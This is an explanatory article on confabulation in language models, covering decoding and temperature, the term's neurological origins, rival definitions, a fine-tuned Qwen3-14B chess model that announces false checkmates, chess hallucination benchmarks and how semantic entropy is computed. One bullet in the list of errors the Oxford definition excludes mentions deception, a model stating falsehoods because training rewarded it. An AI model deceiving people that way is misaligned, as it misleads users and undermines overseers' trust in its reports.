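# Confabulation in language models: false checkmates, semantic entropy and reinforcement learning

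## What confabulation means for a language model

A language model is a program that writes by continuing text. Confabulation is one of several names researchers use for a false statement that such a model makes fluently and without any sign of doubt. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), for example, Kshirsagar reports that a chess-playing model ended its analysis of a position with "This position is CHECKMATE. White wins.", although Black could have blocked the check with a knight.

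The position was ordinary and legal, but the claim about it was false, and nothing in the wording showed that. Knowing how a model writes any sentence helps explain how it can write a false one like this.

### How a model picks its words

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of words that often run to three or four characters, and it writes them one at a time. For each new token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from all the text so far. It turns the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A selection rule then picks a token, the program adds it to the text, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer *s* to a prompt *x* is therefore a product:

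P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Sampling means drawing the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores to probabilities, which widens the gaps between scores when the temperature is below 1 and narrows them when it is above 1.

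If the model gives the letter C a probability of 60% and the letter D 40%, it writes D four times in ten at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of C become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so the probability of D falls below 2%. At temperature 2, the probability of D is 45%.

Programs often trim the list of candidate tokens before drawing one. Top-K sampling keeps only the K most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen total. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used both (K = 50, total 0.9) at temperature 1 to see how a model's answers vary, and drew a single answer at temperature 0.1 to get its best attempt.

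Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always taking the most probable token, so the same prompt gives essentially the same output. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can still cause differences. When Kshirsagar decoded greedily, the same trained chess model produced legal moves on 61 of 100 boards in one run and 58 in another. Kshirsagar attributes the gap to the order in which the hardware carried out low-precision arithmetic.

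No step in this loop compares the sentence with the world. The probabilities carry some information about what the model has learned, which later methods exploit, but the reader never sees them. A token with a probability of 51% looks the same on the page as one with 99%. Good grammar and a confident tone don't help the reader judge whether the sentence is true either. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) rejects fluency as a criterion because current models are fluent by default, so nearly every output would pass. According to *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026), training also contributes because its objectives reward a fluent answer more than a well-judged refusal, so models end up answering questions beyond what they know.

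A model also conditions on the text it has already written, including its mistakes. In the chess example, the model's written analysis declared the game over while discussing captures, before it had named any threats. After that, "CHECKMATE" was a likely continuation regardless of the position on the board. This explanation of the false claim is plausible but unproven, and it requires no special malfunction, because the model produces true sentences by the same process.

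### A word borrowed from neurology

Doctors used the term "confabulation" long before computer scientists did. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Korsakoff first described it in patients with amnesia, and in 1901 Bonhoeffer separated a spontaneous, dream-like form from "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient seems to make up a memory to cover a gap. The patient does not mean to deceive anyone, which is why confabulation is nicknamed "honest lying", a phrase repeated in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

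*Stranger than Fiction* describes a patient, Henry, who correctly reports that he is married with four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been 30 years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says they are adopted, which is also false. He has no reliable memory to draw on, and he sincerely gives an answer that would make sense.

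Such accounts are hard to recognize from their content alone. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) compare two women's answers when a doctor asked how their illnesses began. One described a headache, vomiting and trouble keeping her eyes open. The other described a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school, and her mother calling the doctor. Both stories sound plausible, and the second is recognizable as a confabulation only because we know the woman was 67.

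Some writers on language models prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (March 2023) compared a model's invented facts to an amnesiac's plausible story about an event, made up instead of admitting that he does not know. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) objected that a hallucination is an error of perception, and a model that gives a false answer has not misperceived the prompt. Vannacci (2026) makes much the same objection in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the medical journal *NEJM AI*. "Hallucination" nevertheless remains the common word for false or unsupported output of every sort, and Kim and colleagues cite a study of researchers' views in which 40.46% preferred a third word, "fabrication".

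The comparison with patients soon fails, though, because the errors concern different things. Patients of this kind confabulate about their own lives, including what they did, where they are and what they will do tomorrow. Their impersonal knowledge usually remains fairly intact, and Dalla Barba and La Corte note that they can still retrieve public facts and even make sensible predictions about public events. A language model has no personal past to misremember, and the errors at issue here are about impersonal matters: drugs, dates and chess boards.

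Patients also believe what they say. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes a strong feeling of rightness and a stubborn resistance to correction. One patient in Dalla Barba and La Corte's review tried to leave his hospital room, claiming that a taxi was waiting downstairs. But nobody can infer from a model's unhedged wording that it believes what it says.

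Gap-filling explains only part of confabulation in patients. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain cannot recall episodes from their lives, which is about the largest memory gap possible. Yet they do not confabulate, a finding Dalla Barba and La Corte call uncontroversial. A missing memory is therefore not enough to produce confabulation in people, and it would be rash to assume that missing knowledge explains every false answer from a model.

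### Wrong and arbitrary

The most influential technical definition of confabulation keeps little of the term's meaning in neurology. Farquhar and colleagues at the University of Oxford use "confabulation" only for hallucinations in which a model fluently makes claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". By arbitrary they mean that the answer is "sensitive to irrelevant details such as random seed". The seed is the number that starts off the computer's random draws, and changing it does not change the question.

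Their example is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", which asks about a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutant form of the protein KRAS known as G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. Five draws might come out as follows (the wordings are invented for illustration):

1. Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C.
2. The target of Sotorasib is KRAS G12D.
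3. It acts on the G12C mutant of KRAS.
4. KRAS G12D is the drug's target.
5. Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C.

The difference that matters is the change in meaning between G12C and G12D. Answer 3 is worded differently from answers 1 and 5 but means the same thing. Answers 2 and 4 are confabulations in this sense, and we can call them "arbitrary errors". Answers 1, 3 and 5 are not confabulations because they are correct, but anyone who received only answer 1 got a correct answer partly by luck.

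The two halves of the definition call for different kinds of knowledge. Someone who knows no pharmacology can see that the five answers disagree, but needs to know the drug to say which are wrong. A detector that works without an answer key can test only for disagreement, and has to treat it as a warning that an error is likely. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by the Oxford group OATML with the same title as the paper, gives the key test as repeating the prompt with a different seed and seeing whether the answer changes.

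Farquhar and colleagues are just as definite about what they leave out:

- **Falsehoods learned in training.** A model trained on many pages that repeat a popular misconception, say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, may give the misconception five times out of five.
- **Systematic faults of reasoning or generalisation.** A model that has picked up a wrong rule for leap years will apply it on every draw. OATML includes here the model whose training does not carry over to a new setting.
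- **Deception.** A model may produce a falsehood because training rewarded it for doing so. The Oxford group puts "lies" and "deliberate" in quotation marks, and leaves open how far such words fit a program.

Their reason for drawing the line is that these errors have similar symptoms but different causes, and that a single category for all of them is unhelpful. That seems right, but the definition excludes errors by cause while the test measures behaviour, so the two may not pick out the same errors. Five identical wrong answers show that an error is consistent, but not whether it came from a myth, a bad rule or a reward. A model with a faulty method for long division could also land on a different number each time, so varied wrong answers do not prove that the model lacked the fact.

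### Older ways of sorting hallucinations

Researchers had classified false output differently for years before this. According to Farquhar and colleagues, "hallucination" in machine learning first referred to filling in details that the input did not support, which some engineers did on purpose. In research on text generation, it came to mean content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to a source given to the model, such as an article to summarise.

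Kim and colleagues trace the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to early survey work. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source the model was given, and an extrinsic one adds something that the source gives no means of verifying. Suppose an article says that a bridge opened in 1932. A summary that gives the year as 1923 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the article never mentions a medal, a summary that says the engineer won one contains an extrinsic hallucination, even though the claim may well be true.

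That works for summaries but works badly for a question like the one about Sotorasib, where the model is given no source. Later taxonomies therefore separated factuality from faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world, while a faithfulness hallucination conflicts with what the user supplied or asked for, or with the model's own earlier text. Kim and colleagues also describe a scheme that divides hallucinations into conflicts with the input, the context and facts.

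The false checkmate shows that these categories can overlap. The claim contradicts the source, since the position was in the prompt, and it is also false as a matter of chess. Neither category indicates whether the model would make the same claim if asked again.

Newer definitions of confabulation differ from the older taxonomies, which classify a statement by what it conflicts with. Applying the Oxford definition requires asking the model the same question again and checking whether its answer changes. Both arbitrary errors and errors that the model repeats every time can be intrinsic or extrinsic.

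### Three uses of one word

Only some people now use "confabulation" to mean an arbitrary error. Li and Du, for example, describe it as an answer given without enough knowledge to support it, which leads to replies that are arbitrary or contradict one another across samples.

Kim and colleagues, who include Yarin Gal, a co-author of the Oxford paper, use the word to mean nearly the opposite. They call an error a confabulation if it persists, meaning that the model neither answers correctly nor expresses doubt under any rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting they try. If any of those variations produces the correct answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion".

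Kshirsagar's definition requires neither condition. In the chess work, a confabulation is a confident declaration of checkmate when there is none, and it can be identified from a single output.

| Sense of "confabulation" | Who uses it | What must happen when someone asks again | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary error | Farquhar and colleagues; Li and Du | The meaning of the answer changes across samples of the same prompt | The answer is wrong |
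| Persistent error | Kim and colleagues | No tested rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting brings out a correct answer | The model never expresses doubt under any of them |
| Confident false claim | Kshirsagar | Nothing; one output suffices | The claim is false and the model states it as fact |

The Sotorasib question shows how the definitions in the table differ. If a model answers G12D on one draw and G12C on the next, Farquhar and colleagues would call the wrong answer a clear case of confabulation. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion, because the model gave the right answer under some setting. A reader who saw only the wrong answer, stated firmly, would call it a confabulation in Kshirsagar's loose sense.

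A single case can also meet both Oxford-linked definitions. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the function of STARD10, a protein that transports lipids. One reply said it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, another that it inhibits a step in the formation of sex cells, and a third that it controls the breakdown of fats. All of them were wrong, and no two agreed, so the error is arbitrary. It would also be persistent if no variation of the question ever produced the right answer or an admission of doubt.

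Both groups start from the idea that the model lacks the knowledge or cannot access it, but they disagree about how this affects its answers. Farquhar and colleagues expect such a model to give varying answers. Kim and colleagues expect it never to give the right answer, whether or not its wrong answers vary.

The definition of confabulation matters because people build tools on it. A detector that samples a model five times and flags disagreement will catch the Sotorasib error but miss the Great Wall myth, because all five answers agree. A detector that looks for phrases such as "I am not sure" will miss both, and Kim and colleagues found that signals of this kind did worst on the errors they call confabulations. For chess, a program that applies the rules is much better, since it rejects every false checkmate however often the model repeats it, but nobody has such a program for questions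 about drugs.

The remedies also differ. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a system can respond to an arbitrary error by declining to answer, warning the user or looking the matter up. An error that some rephrasing corrects may need only that rephrasing. Kim and colleagues think an error that persists through every rephrasing probably needs outside information or further training.

The choice of decoding method can make an arbitrary error look like a consistent one. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% probability and the right answer 40%. Repeated sampling at temperature 1 would produce both answers, but greedy decoding would produce the wrong one every time. Kshirsagar's chess model ran under greedy decoding, so a false checkmate from it does not show whether another sample would have included the knight move.

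## The chess model that announced false checkmates

Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, reported the false checkmates in a July 2026 preprint. The project mainly studied whether a model uses reasoning that it carries out without words. Chess suited that question because a program can check whether a move is legal or a position is checkmate. The false claims appeared early in the project, before reward-based training reduced them to nearly zero.

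### Learning chess by imitation

Kshirsagar first used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, to train Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 14 billion parameters. Each of the 12,002 examples paired a chess position, written as a line of text, with a written explanation and the best move according to Stockfish, a chess engine that plays better than any human. The explanations always had the same five headed sections: king safety, checks, captures and trades, threats, and improvement. Deterministic engine checks supplied the facts in them, such as which piece stands where and whether it gives check. Bad training data is therefore an unlikely source of the errors, although the checks may not have covered every phrase.

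The test used 100 fixed positions and greedy decoding. The prompt described the model as a chess grandmaster and gave the position but no list of legal moves. None of the positions was checkmate, so every announcement of checkmate was false. The test cannot show whether the model would recognise a real checkmate.

The fine-tuned model had learned how chess explanations sound, and it followed the required format every time, but it gave a legal move on only 38 boards. It announced checkmate on 28. At least 34 of its answers therefore contained an illegal move and no claim of mate, so false checkmates were a large part of the problem but not all of it. The model matched Stockfish's preferred move on 9 boards. Kshirsagar estimates that random legal moves would match about as often, assuming a typical position offers roughly ten. Ten looks low (one of the boards below offers 32), but a 9% match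 rate is still poor.

Kshirsagar then trained a second version to do part of its reasoning without writing it out. Normally a model turns its hidden state into a word and reads that word back. This version took the hidden state directly as its next input. Kshirsagar replaced the written sections one at a time, starting with the first, using two of these hidden states for each. With one section replaced, 46% of the model's moves were legal. With two replaced, 48% were legal, and the model announced 19 false checkmates. With three replaced, only 19% were legal, and a stopping rule fixed in advance ended the experiment.

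False checkmates fell from 28 to 19, a drop of about a third, though Kshirsagar describes this as "roughly halves". Each version was trained only once. If we treat the two results as independent samples of 100 boards, the gap is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

The two explanations below come from the version that no longer wrote out two sections, king safety and checks. A reader would look for the mistake in those sections.

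### Board A: one legal move

In these diagrams, capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight and P for pawn. It is Black's turn.

```
    a b c d e f g h
8   r . . . r . k .
7   p p . . R . B p
6   . . . b B . p .
5   . . p . n . . .
4   . . . . p . P .
3   . . . . . . . P
2   P P P . K . . .
1   . . . . . . . R
```

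A position is checkmate when the king is under attack and no legal move ends the attack. Black's king on g8 is certainly under attack. White's bishop on e6 gives check along the diagonal through f7, which is empty. The king has five neighbouring squares, and none of them helps:

- **f8 and h8:** White's other bishop, on g7, attacks both.
- **f7:** White's rook on e7 and the bishop on e6 both attack it.
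- **g7:** The king could capture the bishop here, but the rook on e7 guards it along the row.
- **h7:** Black's own pawn is in the way.

Black also cannot capture the bishop on e6. White's rook blocks the rook on e8, Black's bishop moves on squares of the other colour, and neither the knight nor any pawn can reach e6. But Black can block the check by moving the knight from e5 to f7, the only square between the bishop and the king. This is Black's only legal move, so the position is not checkmate.

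The model was one move away from being right, and a hurried human player might miss the knight too. But its explanation was further from correct. It names the rook on e7 as the attacker, though that rook does not attack the king. It also calls the attack a "perpetual check", which is a draw in which one player keeps giving check and the other can never escape the checks for good. A king in perpetual check always has another move, so the phrase contradicts the verdict of checkmate that follows it.

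### Board B: no check at all

```
    a b c d e f g h
8   . . . . . . . .
7   . . . . . . . R
6   . p . . . p . .
5   . . . . r . . .
4   . P . . . . . .
3   P k . K . . P .
2   . . r . . P . P
1   . . . R . . . .
```

Black is again to move, and nothing attacks its king on b3. White's rook on h7 covers the h-file and the seventh row, and the rook on d1 covers the bottom row and d2. White's pawns attack diagonally up the board, so the pawn on a3 covers b4 and the pawn on b4 covers a5 and c5. White's king is two files away from Black's.

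Black has 32 legal moves: 4 with the king, 12 with the rook on c2, 14 with the rook on e5 and 2 with pawns. The model wrote that Black "has 0 legal moves and is in check". It again cited a perpetual check, by the rook on h7, and again declared that White had won.

Misreading the position might explain the error on Board A, where the king really is in check and nearly out of moves, but it can hardly explain the one on Board B. The Board B text comes from a test in which Kshirsagar had replaced the model's internal vectors with a fixed average, but the next set of results shows that this barely changed the totals.

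### The evidence for a memorised script

The two explanations share most of their wording. Both treat material as irrelevant because the game is over. Their 93-character sentences about the threat differ only in one letter of the rook's square, which is "e" in one and "h" in the other.

To see whether this pair was typical, Kshirsagar collected every false checkmate that the silent-reasoning version produced under six test conditions. All six used the same 100 boards and differed only in what happened to the four internal vectors.

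| What filled the four vector positions | Legal moves (of 100) | False checkmates |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own vectors | 48 | 19 |
| One fixed average vector | 48 | 20 |
| Random noise of the same size | 48 | 17 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 22 |
| Padding | 39 | 18 |
| Zeros | 1 | 0 |

That gives 96 texts. Kshirsagar compared each with every other text about a different board, using a standard function in the programming language Python. The function finds stretches of characters that two texts have in common, in the same order, and returns

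similarity = 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both texts

Similarity scores range from 0 for texts with nothing in common to 1 for identical texts. The two sentences about the rook scored 0.99. On average, the false-checkmate texts scored 0.68 against one another, while ordinary explanations of different moves scored 0.27. Both groups use the same section headings, so the headings do not explain the gap. Kshirsagar concludes that some surface feature of a position triggers a memorised script.

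On Board A, four of the five conditions other than zeros produced a claim of mate, but the piece and square claimed to deliver it varied between conditions. The internal vectors also barely changed from board to board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The silent reasoning therefore held little information about the particular position, though the model could still draw on the position in the prompt.

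Still, the comparison is not entirely fair, because the measure counts characters and ignores meaning. All 96 texts argue for the same conclusion, while the ordinary explanations recommend different moves, so we should expect the 96 texts to be more alike. A model that correctly recognised 96 real checkmates might write about them just as repetitively. Explanations of real checkmates would have made a better comparison, but none of the test boards contained one. The 96 texts are also not independent, since the same boards recurred across conditions.

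The script probably comes from training examples in which the game really was over. "0 legal moves and is in check" reads like a fact that a program supplied about a real checkmate. This is a guess, because Kshirsagar does not report how many of the 12,002 examples were checkmates. We also don't know what triggers the script. Given Board B, a nearly trapped king can't be the whole explanation.

### Other false claims about chess

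Smaller models do the same thing more crudely. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on 1,000 to 1,000,000 chess moves and gave it problems that White can solve with a single check or checkmate. After 1,000 or 10,000 examples, most of its suggestions were illegal moves that would have given check or mate if the rules had allowed them. Sometimes it moved a piece that was not on the board. With more examples it mostly stopped inventing pieces, but it still made some illegal moves after a million. Fauber concluded that the aim of chess is easier to learn than its rules, and compared the model to a child who has just learned that you win by trapping the king.

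Language models of moderate size also have trouble keeping track of the board. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models of 3 to 8 billion parameters a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0.0%. In the same study, models learned nothing useful from reinforcement learning unless the prompt listed the legal moves. A model can also choose a correct move while misreading the board. After that training, one model described Black's king as being in the centre of the board when it was in the corner, but still chose a move that gave checkmate. The list in the prompt had marked that move with the symbol for mate.

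Larger models also had trouble producing valid moves. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played complete games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning forfeited 71.9% of their games on average by failing to produce a valid action or move, even though they could ask for a list of legal moves. Reasoning models forfeited 24.4%. The strongest model rated against a chess engine reached about 758 Elo, roughly the level of a casual online player. *Game Arena* (2026), a more recent competition between models, still has a rule that a model loses the game if it keeps proposing illegal moves.

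Kshirsagar's 28% is not an estimate for current frontier models. The best evidence on those models comes from Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*. They asked six models to explain 325 chess moves, split each explanation into small claims, and had a judge model check the claims with chess software. One comment, for example, said that a queen on e4 was centralised, attacked a bishop on b4 and prepared to break through on the e-file. The queen was centralised, but it did not attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file.

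Without access to chess tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.8% of such claims wrong, Claude Opus 4.7 20.8% and GPT-5.4 22.0%. Two models from the family that Kshirsagar used did far worse with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-32B got 44.1% wrong and Qwen3-8B 55.5%. These rates may be too low, because human players usually agreed when the judge marked a claim wrong but also found errors in claims that it had passed.

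The kinds of error also differed. The open-weight models mostly misplaced pieces, misidentified which pieces were attacking which, or suggested illegal moves. Hebbar and colleagues report that frontier models largely avoid such mistakes about the current position and go wrong several moves into a hypothetical continuation. Announcing checkmate on Board B is an error of the first kind. A frontier model is more likely to produce a supposedly winning sequence that doesn't work. All three companies have since released newer models, which may have lower error rates.

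Scores on chess puzzles offer similar evidence, though it varies by model. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 96 on puzzles that ask for checkmate in one move, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 16. These scores are only indirect evidence, because failing to find a checkmate is a different error from announcing one that isn't there.

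False claims that a player can force mate are also harder to catch than false claims that the position is already checkmate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a position that two of six models scored as a forced mate. A shallower Stockfish search did not support that score, but a deeper one found mate in eight moves. Checking whether a position is already checkmate requires no search, so we can be sure that all of Kshirsagar's cases were false.

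A judge that does not check the board can miss these errors when the explanation is well written. Hebbar and colleagues found 264 explanations in which at least half the claims were wrong, and an older automatic judge still rated about 40% of them highly for relevance. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tries to prevent this by instructing its judge to score fluency separately from two kinds of hallucination.

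### Does "confabulation" fit?

Kshirsagar takes the word "confabulation" from Farquhar and colleagues, who use it narrowly to mean an arbitrary error. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it the same way. But Kshirsagar reports no repeated sampling, which *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) recommends for finding such errors.

The model reached the same false conclusion in nearly the same words on about a fifth of the boards, and it kept doing so when noise replaced its internal vectors. This suggests that it was repeating a memorised script, and it seems to have learned a bad rule in training. Farquhar and colleagues would not call this confabulation, because they use the term only for arbitrary errors.

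But the script evidence compares answers about different boards, whereas the Oxford definition concerns whether answers vary when the model is asked about the same board repeatedly. A model can have memorized a script and still start it in only some of the samples for a given position.

Two results suggest that the answers were less settled than they appear. On Board A, adding noise to the internal vectors changed the output from a claim of checkmate to an illegal king move. Across all 100 boards, the same noise changed the chosen move on 18. When Fauber let his small model sample up to 100 times until it produced a legal move, it found far more legal moves than greedy decoding had, and at a temperature of 3.5 it found one on more than 99% of the problems. Neither result is conclusive, because noise inside a model is not the same as a new random seed, and Fauber's model was over a hundred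 times smaller.

The systematic reading seems more likely, and "confabulation" fits these claims only in the loose sense of a confident falsehood. A small experiment would settle the question by drawing ten answers at temperature 1 for each of the 19 boards on which the silent-reasoning version announced checkmate. The error would be consistent if nearly all the answers repeated the claim, but if the claim appeared in only some answers for the same board, the term Kshirsagar borrowed would be right.

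## How semantic entropy is computed

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, not in wording. Ten answers about one chess board are easy to sort by meaning, because each one either announces checkmate or does not, but ten sentences about a cancer drug are harder. A program that compares them letter by letter may find ten different answers even if all ten name the same protein. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in their 2024 *Nature* paper.

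### Doubt about words and doubt about answers

Entropy is a number for how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. H is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all of them are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An even split between two outcomes gives 0.69 nats, and an even split among ten gives 2.30.

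Treating every distinct string of words as a separate outcome overstates a language model's uncertainty when different strings mean the same thing, as Kuhn and colleagues show. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. If it answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and the model is plainly unsure. If it instead answers "Paris" (50%), "It's Paris" (40%) and "London" (10%), the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although 90% of the answers now name Paris. Combining the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.33.

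Full sentences make this worse, because there are many more ways to phrase a sentence than a single word. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 70B, an open-weight chat model, was asked which sector of construction refineries and mills belong to. It wrote three differently worded sentences that all named the industrial sector. Wording-level entropy wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not. Asked which country has fado as its national music, the model wrote almost the same sentence about Portugal every time, and neither measure flagged the answer.

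### From samples to meaning clusters

The calculation begins with several sampled answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten for each question, and their blog post suggests that about five are plenty. The temperature matters somewhat, because the samples mostly repeat the model's most likely answer if it is too low and turn into nonsense if it is too high. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 in their *Nature* paper and report little sensitivity to such details. The two papers tested different models, which may explain the difference.

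The program then uses entailment to determine which answers mean the same thing. One statement entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a form of KRAS", but the reverse is not true, because the second statement doesn't specify the mutation. The program therefore groups two answers together only if each entails the other. A one-way test would let the vague answer match both G12C and G12D, which should be in separate groups.

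The program attaches the question to each answer before comparing the answers, because an answer such as "G12C" can't be true or false on its own.

Another language model is used to check whether answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a fairly small model that other researchers had trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They labelled 300 answers by hand from each of two question sets and found that the model classified sameness of meaning correctly 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and about 95% of the time on questions about a supporting passage. At a temperature of 1.5, however, many answers to the passage questions were jumbles of words from the passage, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%.

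For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, and asked it whether one possible answer entails another. Although this uses one language model to check another, the checker's task is easier than answering the question, since it only has to detect that G12C and G12D differ.

The program then clusters the answers one at a time, starting a cluster with the first. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, adds it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other, and starts a new cluster if none match. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program rarely has to test them all. If all ten are paraphrases of one answer, it needs only 9 comparisons.

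This shortcut assumes that if A matches B in meaning and B matches C, then A matches C. The classifier's mistakes can break this assumption. Suppose it matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, all three answers land in one cluster and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins it and C is left alone, and the entropy is 0.64 when each answer counts equally. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter, but when they inspected the outputs, they usually found the groupings clear-cut.

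### Ten answers about Sotorasib

Suppose a model gives ten answers to the Sotorasib question, invented here for illustration. Five say that the drug targets KRAS G12C, three say KRAS G12D, and two name EGFR, a different protein. If every answer counts equally, the clusters have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2)

H = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats

An even split between two meanings would give an entropy of 0.69 and an even split among three would give 1.10, so these answers are nearly as scattered as an even three-way split.

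Now suppose all ten answers are paraphrases of "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C". They form a single cluster with probability 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, H = 0.

Wording-level entropy may be the same for both sets. If the ten sentences in a set are all worded differently and count equally, it is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, whether or not they mean the same thing. It equals semantic entropy only when the model always uses the same sentence for the same meaning.

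| Ten answers | Cluster sizes | Semantic entropy | Wording-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three meanings, every sentence different | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 2.30 |
| Three meanings, one fixed sentence for each | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| One meaning, every sentence different | 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| One meaning, one fixed sentence | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last step is to compare H with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a system would flag the mixed answers and pass the paraphrases. The *Nature* paper does not set a single value, and the right one depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal. A threshold chosen for ten samples may not work for five, because the highest possible score falls from 2.30 to 1.61.

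Entropy is more useful than a count of the clusters because it also reflects their sizes. A nine-to-one split and a five-to-five split both have two clusters, but the even split is clearly more worrying, and its entropy is higher (0.69 versus 0.33).

Semantic entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so the five correct answers in the example have the same score, 1.03, as the five wrong ones. The score would also be 1.03 if the model had written G12D five times and G12C three times. Ten answers of G12D would score zero, just as ten correct answers would.

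### Counting answers or weighting them

The example above uses what Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy. The probability of a cluster is the number of answers in it divided by the total number of answers, so the calculation requires only the text of the answers. They devised this version for models whose token probabilities were unavailable, as GPT-4's were when they ran their experiments.

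The main version of the method also uses the probability the model gave to each answer. This creates a problem with length, because an answer's probability shrinks with every token added. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a thirty-token answer 0.04, even though the model's confidence was the same at every step.

Length normalisation corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities of the N tokens instead of adding them:

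length-normalised P(s | x) = exp[(1/N) × Σ log P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁, x)]

Both answers now get 0.9. The correction amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped in preliminary experiments but concede that it has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the assumption can fail, for example when the expected answer is a short phrase and a long reply is a sign of uncertainty.

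The program adds these values within each cluster and divides each sum by the total for all clusters, because the sums alone could exceed one and so would not be probabilities. Suppose each of the five G12C answers has a normalised probability of 0.8, each G12D answer 0.6 and each EGFR answer 0.5. The cluster sums are 4.0, 1.8 and 1.0. Dividing by 6.8 gives 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, so H is 0.95, compared with 1.03 from counting.

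The weighted version counts a sentence's probability twice unless the program removes duplicates, because a more probable sentence turns up more often in the sample and also carries more weight each time. The practical effect seems small, since Farquhar and colleagues found that the weighted and discrete versions performed about equally well.

Counting has a different weakness, because ten samples can miss some meanings altogether. An answer that a model gives 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. Entropy computed from counts therefore tends to be too low. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this on four small open-weight models by comparing the discrete score with a weighted score from 100 samples, which they treated as the true value.

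McCabe and colleagues borrow their correction from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen only once to estimate how many a survey missed. Suppose ten answers form clusters of 5, 3, 1 and 1. Two answers are alone in their clusters, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10, or 80%. Dividing the four observed meanings by 0.8 gives an estimate of five in total. If the clusters are 5, 3 and 2, no answer is alone, and the estimate stays at three. This method fails if all ten answers differ in meaning, because the coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues handle that case with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another.

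### The change of formula between 2023 and 2024

The 2023 and 2024 papers define semantic entropy identically but estimate it differently. Kuhn and colleagues averaged the negative log-probabilities of the clusters:

H ≈ −(1/K) × Σ log P(C)

where K is the number of clusters. The *Nature* paper weights each cluster by its own probability, after rescaling the probabilities to add up to one:

H ≈ −Σ P(C) log P(C)

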